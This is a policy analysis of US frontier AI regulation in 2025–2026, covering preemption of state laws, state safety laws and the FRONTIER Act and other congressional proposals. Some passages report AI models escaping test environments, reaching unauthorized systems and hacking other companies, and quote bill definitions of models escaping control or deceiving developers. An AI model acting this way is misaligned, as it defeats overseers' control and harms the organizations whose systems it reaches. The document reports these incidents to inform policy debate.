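Republican leaders returned to the idea of blocking state AI laws in November 2025. By November 17, House leaders were considering using the annual defense bill to do it, and the next day Trump posted in support of overriding the states. Thune had likewise looked for a must-pass bill to carry self-driving car legislation in 2018 and 2021.

This time the sponsors would have needed at least seven Democratic senators. Bullock wrote on November 24, before anyone had published the text, that the effort was unlikely to succeed. He thought any future moratorium would have to come with some federal AI policy to attract those votes. The attempt failed. In the spring of 2026, the law firm Jenner & Block wrote in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that every effort to preempt state AI laws through legislation had so far been unsuccessful.

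### The order of December 11

Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) on December 11, 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law this way, so the order directs federal agencies to take five main steps using the powers they already have.

- Within 30 days, the Attorney General had to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws.
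- Within 90 days, by March 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of their broadband money, and other agencies would consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to explain by the same date when its governing statute overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
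- Within 90 days of the Commerce list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
- White House advisers had to draft a recommendation to Congress for a law preempting state AI rules.

The order's exemptions for child safety, data centers, and state governments' own purchases and use of AI limit only the recommendation to Congress. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, although the White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

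**Lawsuits.** The Justice Department created the task force and, on April 24, 2026, joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's AI law, the only state law the order specifically criticizes. The law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring. Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon said laws of this kind force companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

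Seven weeks later, an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026), found no indication that the White House had gone to court against a state AI law. The story seems to overlook the Colorado case, perhaps because xAI had started it and the department's press statement about joining it did not mention the task force. Colorado has since revised its law, so the administration's main target no longer exists in its original form. It is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed to the revision.

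The only ruling so far favored the state. Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, starting in August 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department then filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its views in a case between other parties. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but it took no side on whether the judge should block the law.

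On September 4 the judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on image "nudification," and xAI appealed the same day. He found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favor, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. His main reasons were that xAI had waited almost three months after the law's passage to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The decision therefore leaves open whether federal law limits state AI laws, and the suit did not rest on preemption. The administration's choice to enter the case was also odd, because it had promised to leave consumer protection alone.

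The threat covers *non-deployment funds*, the part of each state's broadband grant that it will not need for building networks. One analyst estimated that these funds total more than $22 billion nationally. According to the legal analysis site Lawfare, the order relies on statutory provisions on how states' plans are approved and how states may use the money. Those provisions come from the 2021 infrastructure law, which set no conditions about AI. Five months before the order, the Senate voted against linking broadband money to state AI laws.

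It is unclear whether the administration has carried out the threat, or whether the Commerce Department has ever published its list. In June the head of the agency that runs the program promised guidance "this summer" on about $20 billion in delayed funds (Roll Call, 2026, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*). In early September the agency indicated that more guidance was not coming soon (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting at the end of that month (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

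The delay may have served the administration's purpose anyway. In April some Missouri lawmakers hesitated to advance an AI bill because they feared losing $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). A state that lost its money could argue in court that Congress never authorized the condition, but one that is still waiting has less to sue over.

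The FTC published a proposed statement on July 1, almost four months late, and took comments until July 31. It argues that a state law forcing a company to change a model's accurate answers forces the company to deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. The FTC concluded that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) criticizes the statement, and the FTC's argument does look weak compared with the one in *Geier*, where Honda could point to a detailed federal standard and the recorded reasons for it. The FTC has only a general ban on deception, and a policy statement explains how an agency interprets a law but does not bind courts.

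The FCC's assignment is the more direct threat to state laws on frontier developers, because those laws mostly require disclosure. But its deadline starts only when Commerce publishes the list. A company or state could also dispute the FCC's power over AI models, since the agency regulates communications networks.

Most states kept working on AI legislation. States had enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to S&P Global. Legislators introduced more bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them. An industry association found in December that state regulation was still expanding and that both parties were interested in it (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

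### Three laws for frontier developers

Three state laws, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, address the risk that a very capable model contributes to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack. All three require developers to publish a *safety framework*, a document describing how they evaluate and reduce catastrophic risks. They also require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

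California and New York place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 also applies only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fines can reach $1 million per violation under SB 53 and $1 million for a first violation in New York. The start dates and reporting deadlines below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the audit date comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

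| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report required |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

SB 53 shortens its reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also protects employees who report dangers.

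Illinois's legislature approved the audit bill almost unanimously in spring 2026, when Trump's order was already in force. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the threat, saying, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." The bill requires an auditor to check whether the company is following its own safety policies, which goes further than requiring the company to publish them.

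These duties are light. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. He also doubts that the Illinois audits will work as written, because the developer pays the auditor. Auditors may therefore compete to be the least troublesome, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write rules to prevent this. New York's financial regulator has some power to write rules, but Bullock expects practical and constitutional limits on how closely it can supervise companies based in California.

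The safety case in the 2026 car bill has a similar weakness. But a state that distrusts a robotaxi company's safety case can keep the company's cars off the road, whereas none of the three AI laws requires a developer to get a permit before releasing a model.

That makes the usual complaint about a patchwork of state laws weaker here than it was for cars. The three laws overlap heavily, so a developer can publish one framework that satisfies all of them. The opponents' better argument is that one state can effectively regulate the whole country. S&P Global reported that two House Republicans, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, asked for the RAISE Act to be added to the administration's list of targets because it would make New York a "de facto national regulator". A developer releases the same model everywhere, so it cannot do what Waymo did and start in convenient states, leaving New York for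 later. But Waymo's pause on freeway rides showed that one state's rules can change a car service nationwide too.

### Federal action without a statute

Federal officials also test frontier models, without a law written for the purpose. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. It is a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards and does not regulate. In August 2024, NIST announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the office, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, access to their major new models before and after release. No statute establishes CAISI, although a 2026 House draft bill would, so it depends on NIST's general research authority and the Commerce Department's continued interest.

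The administration took frontier risks more seriously after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to find and exploit security flaws. Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), to evaluate frontier models' offensive cyber abilities before release. The order rests on the president's authority to direct federal agencies, so it can require the NSA to offer evaluations but cannot require companies to participate. Bullock reports that senior officials had also considered mandatory licensing, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's drug approvals.

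The Commerce Department went much further on June 12, 2026, when it used its export control powers to prohibit Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the Mythos class. Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the rule covered foreign nationals in the country as well as abroad. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone.

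Commerce's export powers come mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a law meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries. Bullock objects that the government was caught unprepared, relied on authority that was not designed for frontier AI and might not survive a legal challenge, and gave the company no chance to contest the decision first. He takes no position on whether the decision was wise, which depends on how serious the security flaw behind it was. The restriction did not become a lasting ban on such models. Anthropic made a successor, Fable 5.2, generally available in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

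### How these powers compare with NHTSA's

| Measure | Binds companies? | Who can end it | Source of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Yes | NHTSA | 1966 vehicle safety act |
| NHTSA recalls | Yes | NHTSA or a court | 1966 vehicle safety act |
| CAISI testing agreements | Only those that sign | The administration | NIST's general research role |
| NSA-led testing program | No | The president | Executive order |
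| Export controls on Fable 5 | Yes | Commerce Department or a court | Export law written for other purposes |
| State frontier laws | Yes | The state, a court or Congress | State legislation |

NHTSA also had to interpret an old statute as covering driving software, but that software drives a car, and Congress had told the agency to protect people from unreasonably dangerous cars. Export law has no comparable connection to most AI risks. It lets the government keep a model from foreigners, but it has no test for whether the model is safe enough for Americans to use.

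NHTSA can also match its response to the problem. Its investigation of Avride led to a software update, and it gave Tesla extra time to answer questions about the Cybercab. The Commerce Department did not have the power to take a less drastic step with Fable 5. The ban on foreign access took the model away from every customer, regardless of how many posed a risk.

The voluntary programs can find a problem before release, which NHTSA usually cannot do with a car, but CAISI has no authority to order a fix. A developer that dislikes the results could stop cooperating, and a future president could end either program without Congress, much as the Trump administration left AV STEP unfinished.

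The gap is clearest in incident reporting. The 1966 Act let NHTSA order companies to report crashes, but no federal agency has used a comparable power to make frontier developers report safety incidents. Of the three state laws, only California's is in force, and a revived moratorium without a federal replacement would suspend it.

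## The frontier AI bills of 2026

Between June and November 2026, members of Congress worked on four plans for a federal law on frontier AI developers, but none has become law. At least three of the plans would make developers report safety incidents, which no federal law now requires. They differ most on state law. The first would have frozen state laws on model development for three years, while the latest would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones.

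### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had asked for data on stalled robotaxis, released the Great American AI Act on June 4 as a discussion draft, a text that members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and covered schools, layoffs, research and cybersecurity as well as frontier models.

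The frontier rules applied to companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California uses, and had more than $50 million in annual revenue. Companies above $500 million would have had to publish and follow a safety framework for *catastrophic risk*. In the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The harm has to come about in one of three ways:

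- the model helps someone develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with assistance that is not publicly available;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Developers would have had to report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as under California's SB 53.

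The draft went further than California on auditing. A large developer would have had to hire an *independent verification organization*, a private auditor licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. The auditor would have checked whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate. An adequate framework had to reduce the risk until the model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. So a model that might speed up medical research could pass with a larger risk of catastrophe than one that writes advertisements, and the draft set no upper limit on that risk.

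The draft would have made auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. That would have removed one reason for an auditor to be careful. CAISI could have revoked the license of an auditor that was not independent, and the draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI through 2029.

In return for these duties, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office expected it to displace several laws, including the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking. States could still have regulated how people use or deploy AI, and common-law claims would have survived. State attorneys general could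 also have helped enforce the federal rules, a role the 2025 moratorium had not offered them.

Development would have been hard to separate from deployment. A state law requiring a company to test a model before releasing it could count as regulating either one. Congress had the same trouble separating operation from performance in the self-driving car bills.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Three of the draft's six sponsors were Democrats, so the rejection cannot have been unanimous. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group for AI regulation, called the preemption a "generational mistake". His group had begun running ads in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.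 The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed preemption.

Labor unions also objected, even though the draft had a long section on workers. The section would have made employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff and estimate the share of job losses it caused. Most of the rest of the section ordered surveys, forecasts and reports. It called for a study of a program to support displaced workers but did not create one. This was much less than the transportation unions had wanted from a self-driving car bill. Some in the industry were also unhappy, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

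### The FRONTIER Act

The same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. After taking comments for seven weeks, they kept only the parts of the June draft that concerned the Commerce Department and dropped the workforce section, according to a press release on Capitol Releases.

The new bill sets stricter requirements for larger developers. Any company that has trained a model above the computing threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents, which now include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A *large* developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would also have to publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. For a *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent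 over three years, an outside auditor would have to assess the company continuously, with access to unredacted records.

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said tying the rules to development spending would spare smaller innovators, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Because of the revenue test, though, a company that spent billions on training and sold almost nothing would have only the basic duties.

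The thresholds may also become outdated. The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise them by rule, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but the summary lists no power to lower them. If developers learn to train a dangerous model with less computing power, Congress might have to act again to cover it.

The June draft had no emergency procedure for taking a dangerous model off the market. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure has several steps:

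1. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. That order expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days, and needs a fresh finding for each renewal.
3. The company can demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. It can then go to federal court in Washington.
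4. The Secretary must lift the order once the company meets its conditions or the risk has passed.

Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime. NHTSA's maximum penalty for an unreported crash is $27,874 a day.

Under the FRONTIER Act, this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI called the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 an abrupt "de facto licensing regime" and cited them as proof that Congress needed to legislate. The Act would give a company in Anthropic's position a hearing, access to a judge and an expiry date for the restrictions. An administration could perhaps still use export controls if it described the danger as foreign access rather than an imminent catastrophe.

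Outside an emergency, the company decides whether to release a model. ARI objected that developers would weigh the costs and benefits themselves while having a strong incentive to release. Carmakers certify their own vehicles in much the same way, but NHTSA at least specifies how quickly a car must stop. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for the frameworks. NHTSA's slow progress on a standard for automated driving suggests this deadline is ambitious.

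*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only one line of the bill, in the definitions, creates the office that would write these rules. The same office would have to license the auditors, police their conflicts of interest and process their reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the related site GreaterWrong, criticizes the July bill for dropping the June draft's protections for employees of AI companies who report violations. The July bill kept a channel that accepts confidential reports from the public, but an employee could be fired for using it.

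The preemption clause became narrower and lasted longer. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect minors, regulate companies that deploy or use AI, and apply their general laws. The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets, which suggests that the clause also covers laws already on the books, despite the word "new."

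The three-year limit on preemption is gone, which ARI said would permanently constrain the states. In 2018, five Democratic senators asked for such a limit in the self-driving car bill. The summary also has no provision delaying preemption until the federal requirements are ready, so California could lose its rules while the new office is still hiring.

Even so, the narrower clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the bill. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI developers, called the bill the strongest safety proposal to date. AVERI could be expected to support a bill that requires audits, but Purser had also worried about the June draft and credited the sponsors with listening.

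An incident that week helped the sponsors' case. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that one of the country's most advanced AI models had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models and asked for a committee vote in September. He was responding to an incident, probably the one Houchin had described, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed no action after the bill's referral to two committees.

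### The Senate negotiations

John Thune, the majority leader, took up AI with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune had spent four years on self-driving car bills and had learned how much depended on Democratic votes. The senators had published no text, but in September Reuters reported the terms, citing two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms.

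The Senate draft would create a *duty of care*, a general legal obligation on developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company complies with a framework rule by writing a plan and following it. Under a duty of care, a company that followed its plan could still break the law if the plan was careless. A duty of care also leaves more to judges, so a company can't know in advance exactly what will satisfy them.

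The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can stop a release only when the danger is imminent. The senators had not agreed on how much power to give the government or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. The draft would override state AI laws, though it was unclear how many.

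Cruz scheduled a committee vote before the August recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to concentrate on children's online safety. In September he said the committee might try again.

### The proposals of November 19

On November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, and would create civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it would bring in outsiders to check the companies' work and leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

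Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act the same day and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The update also appears to let states keep stricter laws, which would reverse the July bill's approach, though the extent of the reversal will depend on the full text.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July version | Senate draft | SAFE AI Act outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
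| Who is covered | Frontier developers; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending | Developers of the most advanced models | Frontier developers |
| Main duties | Safety framework, incident reports, licensed auditor | The same, plus continuous assessment of the largest | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Safety framework, incident reports, outside checks |
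| Who enforces | CAISI licenses auditors; federal and state attorneys general sue | New Commerce office; federal and state attorneys general sue | Undecided in September | Federal government, with civil penalties |
| Power to stop a model | No emergency power | Temporary orders for imminent catastrophic risk | Government can block release | Emergency orders for serious, immediate danger |
| State law | Three-year ban on laws about model development | Permanent ban on state frontier safety duties | Overrides state AI laws | Floor; states can be stricter |
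| Status | Replaced in part by the July bill | In committee; Trahan is revising it | No published text in September | No bill text yet |

That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also proposed terms for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Although he opposes a general pause, he also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The congressional proposals include no such wait. Their emergency powers deal with a model that is already dangerous, while Amodei's delay would slow every large step, dangerous or not.

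David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that a leading company was asking for rules that would protect its position. Anthropic can afford auditors more easily than a startup can. But a ban on a company quickly using its best model to build its next one would restrict the leaders most, because they have the best models.

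### How the freeze became a floor

The change was uneven. The June draft would block many state laws temporarily, and the July bill would block fewer laws permanently. In September, Senate negotiators still wanted to override state laws. Only the two November proposals, written mostly by Democrats, would leave stricter state laws in place.

The sponsors narrowed the clause because House Democrats were hostile to the June draft and Trahan needed votes from her own party. They made the change while taking comments from the groups that had attacked the clause. Democratic hostility doesn't explain why they also removed the three-year limit. Perhaps they made the narrower ban permanent to keep Republicans and companies interested, since a ban that expires in three years gives a company little certainty.

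Some conservatives also dislike preemption, as the fight over the 2025 moratorium showed. On September 16 a coalition wrote to Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, asking for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. The signers of the letter, which ARI (2026) published, include Common Cause, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. One conservative signature does not show broad conservative opposition. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act is better evidence, because she is a Republican member of Congress from a state that had reason to defend its own AI laws.

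But conservatives remain divided. In October, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal framework had to be "a unifying, preemptive statute" because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing.

The summer's incidents gave advocates of a federal floor a new argument. In their letter, they cited several incidents involving groups of AI models, along with accounts from whistleblowers, and said Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. In November Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. But the incidents also strengthen the case for federal rules, and Houchin had used one to promote a bill that would displace state law. They made members of Congress want to act but did not settle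 whether state or federal law should prevail.

After the November 3 elections, Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. They note that AI was rarely a headline issue in the campaign, so the result is not a verdict on any of these bills. But it changes what Democrats have to concede. In June, Trahan was in the minority and could get a federal law only by offering Republicans something, and Republicans most wanted preemption. After the elections, a Democrat could expect better terms by waiting.

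The timing fits this explanation, since the two floor proposals appeared 16 days after the vote. But the SAFE AI Act's sponsors must have started work before then, and advocates had asked for a floor in September. The elections probably did more to change Trahan's bill than to create the SAFE AI Act.

A federal floor would not give companies the main thing they wanted from a federal law, which was uniform rules. They would have federal duties and still have to follow any stricter state rule, so the strictest state could set the terms for the whole country. Peters, the California Democrat who cosponsored the July bill, had promised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", and Trahan had promised a single national standard. A Republican who joined them for that reason may not support a floor. Dingell left the self-driving car bill in February when her allies objected to its terms,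 and Obernolte could now face the same choice on the Republican side.

### Who would write the law

The June draft would have gone to many committees, because its sections on layoffs, fraud, cybersecurity and energy laboratories fall under different chairmen, each of whom could have delayed it. The sponsors partly solved this by introducing only the Commerce sections, but the House still referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees: Energy and Commerce, where Trahan sits, and Science, Space, and Technology, where Obernolte chairs a subcommittee.

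Science oversees NIST, which houses CAISI, while Energy and Commerce oversees consumer products and interstate trade. In mid-June, the House Science Committee (2026) produced its own text to write CAISI into law under a slightly different name. The June draft would have made CAISI the licensing authority, which favored Science's agency. The July bill gave that power to a new Commerce Department official and sent the yearly report on the auditing market to Energy and Commerce and its Senate counterpart. That would leave Science with less to oversee.

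The Senate dispute is within the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell is the committee's senior Democrat, but Klobuchar represented the Democrats in the talks with Cruz and Thune. Cantwell said in March that she was "committed" to a federal standard, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). By October she had published her own frontier framework. She wants the government to lead the testing itself, with help from the national laboratories and experts in cybersecurity, biodefense and nuclear security, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

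The House bills rely on private auditors whom the companies hire. The main weakness of the Illinois audits is that the auditors depend on the developer for their income, which government testers would not. But the government would need testers who understand the models at least as well as the companies do, and it would compete with those companies to hire them. The June draft tried to make hiring easier by letting CAISI pay experts more than the normal federal scale.

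Cantwell is the natural choice to chair the committee in January, so her view on testing may matter more than what Cruz and Klobuchar agreed in the autumn. She also chaired it in 2021, when it rejected Thune's final self-driving car proposal.

### The White House and the last weeks of the session

President Trump wants a national law that displaces state AI rules. His December 2025 order told advisers to draft one, and the White House published a framework in March 2026. Its policy toward developers has been less consistent. In June, the administration set up voluntary reviews and then forced Fable 5 off the market. That month it also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Because the administration can do this without a statute, it has less need for one, and a bill like the FRONTIER Act would limit the president's power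 as well as the companies.

Until January 2029, a Democratic Congress will still need the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to enact a law. It will also need some Republican votes in the Senate while the filibuster lasts. Both requirements favor a compromise on preemption, but the November proposals have moved away from one.

This Congress ends in early January. The annual defense bill, which Republican leaders tried to use in 2025 to block state AI laws, is again one of the few bills that must pass before members leave. It does not appear to include any of the four proposals. The SAFE AI Act had no legislative text on November 19, and Beyer said its sponsors were still seeking advice from experts and the committees. That is late to add it to a defense bill that Congress usually finishes in December. A short clause blocking state laws would be much easier to attach than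 a system of licensed auditors and emergency orders, but it would again need Democratic votes in the Senate.

If nothing passes before this Congress ends, Obernolte, Trahan and the others can reintroduce their bills, but Democrats will choose which version the committees take up first.

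## Which causes carry over from cars to AI

The sponsors of any AI bill the committees take up in 2027 will face some of the groups that stopped the car bills. The Consumer Federation of America asked senators to delay the car bill after the Tempe crash in 2018. In 2026 it urged Congress to drop the Great American AI Act, the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, rather than amend it. The AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department fought Thune's car amendment in 2021 and published *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws* in 2025. But a group can oppose two bills for different reasons, and sponsors can address some reasons more easily than others.

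### Lawsuits

From 2018 on, the two sides on the car bills disagreed over arbitration and the right to sue, and some conservatives still blame trial lawyers for stalling the legislation. In a Washington Examiner column, *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) called the industry that profits from crash injuries the biggest obstacle to safer cars.

The same lawyers have taken positions on AI. Sean Domnick wrote in a statement for the American Association for Justice to a Senate forum on AI, "Without public accountability, there is no safety." In 2025 the association's column in Advocate Magazine, *The House version of the “big, beautiful bill” would block consumer protections*, objected to the budget bill's AI moratorium. The association also opposed a provision in the bill aimed at outside investors who finance lawsuits.

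The frontier AI bills give trial lawyers much less to fight. The June draft preserved common-law claims, and July's FRONTIER Act leaves states their "generally applicable laws", which should include negligence law. The act's preemption section does not mention common law by name, so a developer could argue that a verdict punishing it for hiding a risk amounts to a state disclosure rule. Carmakers could have made a similar argument under the 2017 Senate bill, but it would be weaker here because the act expressly protects laws that do not single out AI developers.

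The two published bills shield auditors, but not developers, from lawsuits. Under the July text, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed auditor only over death or serious physical injury, and only for willful misconduct. They would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and an auditor that had followed the rules would win automatically.

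Other members of Congress want to make it easier to sue developers. Marsha Blackburn, whose withdrawal sank the 2025 moratorium, drafted a bill in March 2026 that would create a federal right to sue, according to the text from her office. The draft would require developers to reduce harms they could reasonably foresee, according to the law firm Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. It would also protect "a body of common law" from preemption, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. In October, a House Democrat proposed another draft to help injured people sue, on the same day Cantwell released her frontier framework (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

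Among the AI proposals, the closest parallel to the arbitration fight is Blackburn's draft, which would limit contract terms in which customers give up claims. Such terms matter less for catastrophic risk, because most victims of a biological attack or a large-scale hack would have no contract with the developer.

Liability is a weaker obstacle to federal AI law than it was to self-driving car legislation. It could become a serious one if companies asked for immunity in return for accepting federal control of their models, because trial lawyers would then have a reason to oppose the legislation.

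### Jobs

Unions fought the car bills to protect drivers, and every major bill before 2026 left out heavy trucks to satisfy them. On AI, unions have mostly defended states' power to protect all kinds of workers. In June 2025, the AFL-CIO and 29 national unions called the states "our last line of defense" in a letter to senators about worker surveillance, software that decides whom to fire, and automated manipulation of wages (AFL-CIO, 2025).

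Labor also rejected the five-year compromise between Cruz and Blackburn. In a June 30, 2025 letter, the AFL-CIO called it "dangerously worse than the original version" and backed Cantwell and Markey's amendment to strike the provision. That November, when Republican leaders considered using the defense bill, the AFL-CIO wrote to House members on behalf of 64 unions with nearly 15 million members.

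The layoff provisions in the June 2026 draft did not win labor over. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions said "Hard no" and called the draft a giveaway to "a handful of trillion-dollar companies". Forty groups, including the AFL-CIO, called for a federal baseline focused on workers' rights and livelihoods, with states free to go further, in a letter published by the Economic Policy Institute.

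The July bill dropped those provisions, but its narrower preemption clause would let states keep regulating employers that use AI to monitor or dismiss staff. So the sponsors could meet most of the unions' stated objections without wrecking their bill, whereas requiring a human operator in every robotaxi would have wrecked the car bills.

Labor remains a strong obstacle to any broad ban on state AI laws, and probably a weaker one to a narrow frontier bill. But Democrats could oppose even a narrow bill if they decide that a major AI law must address layoffs.

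### The people who would benefit

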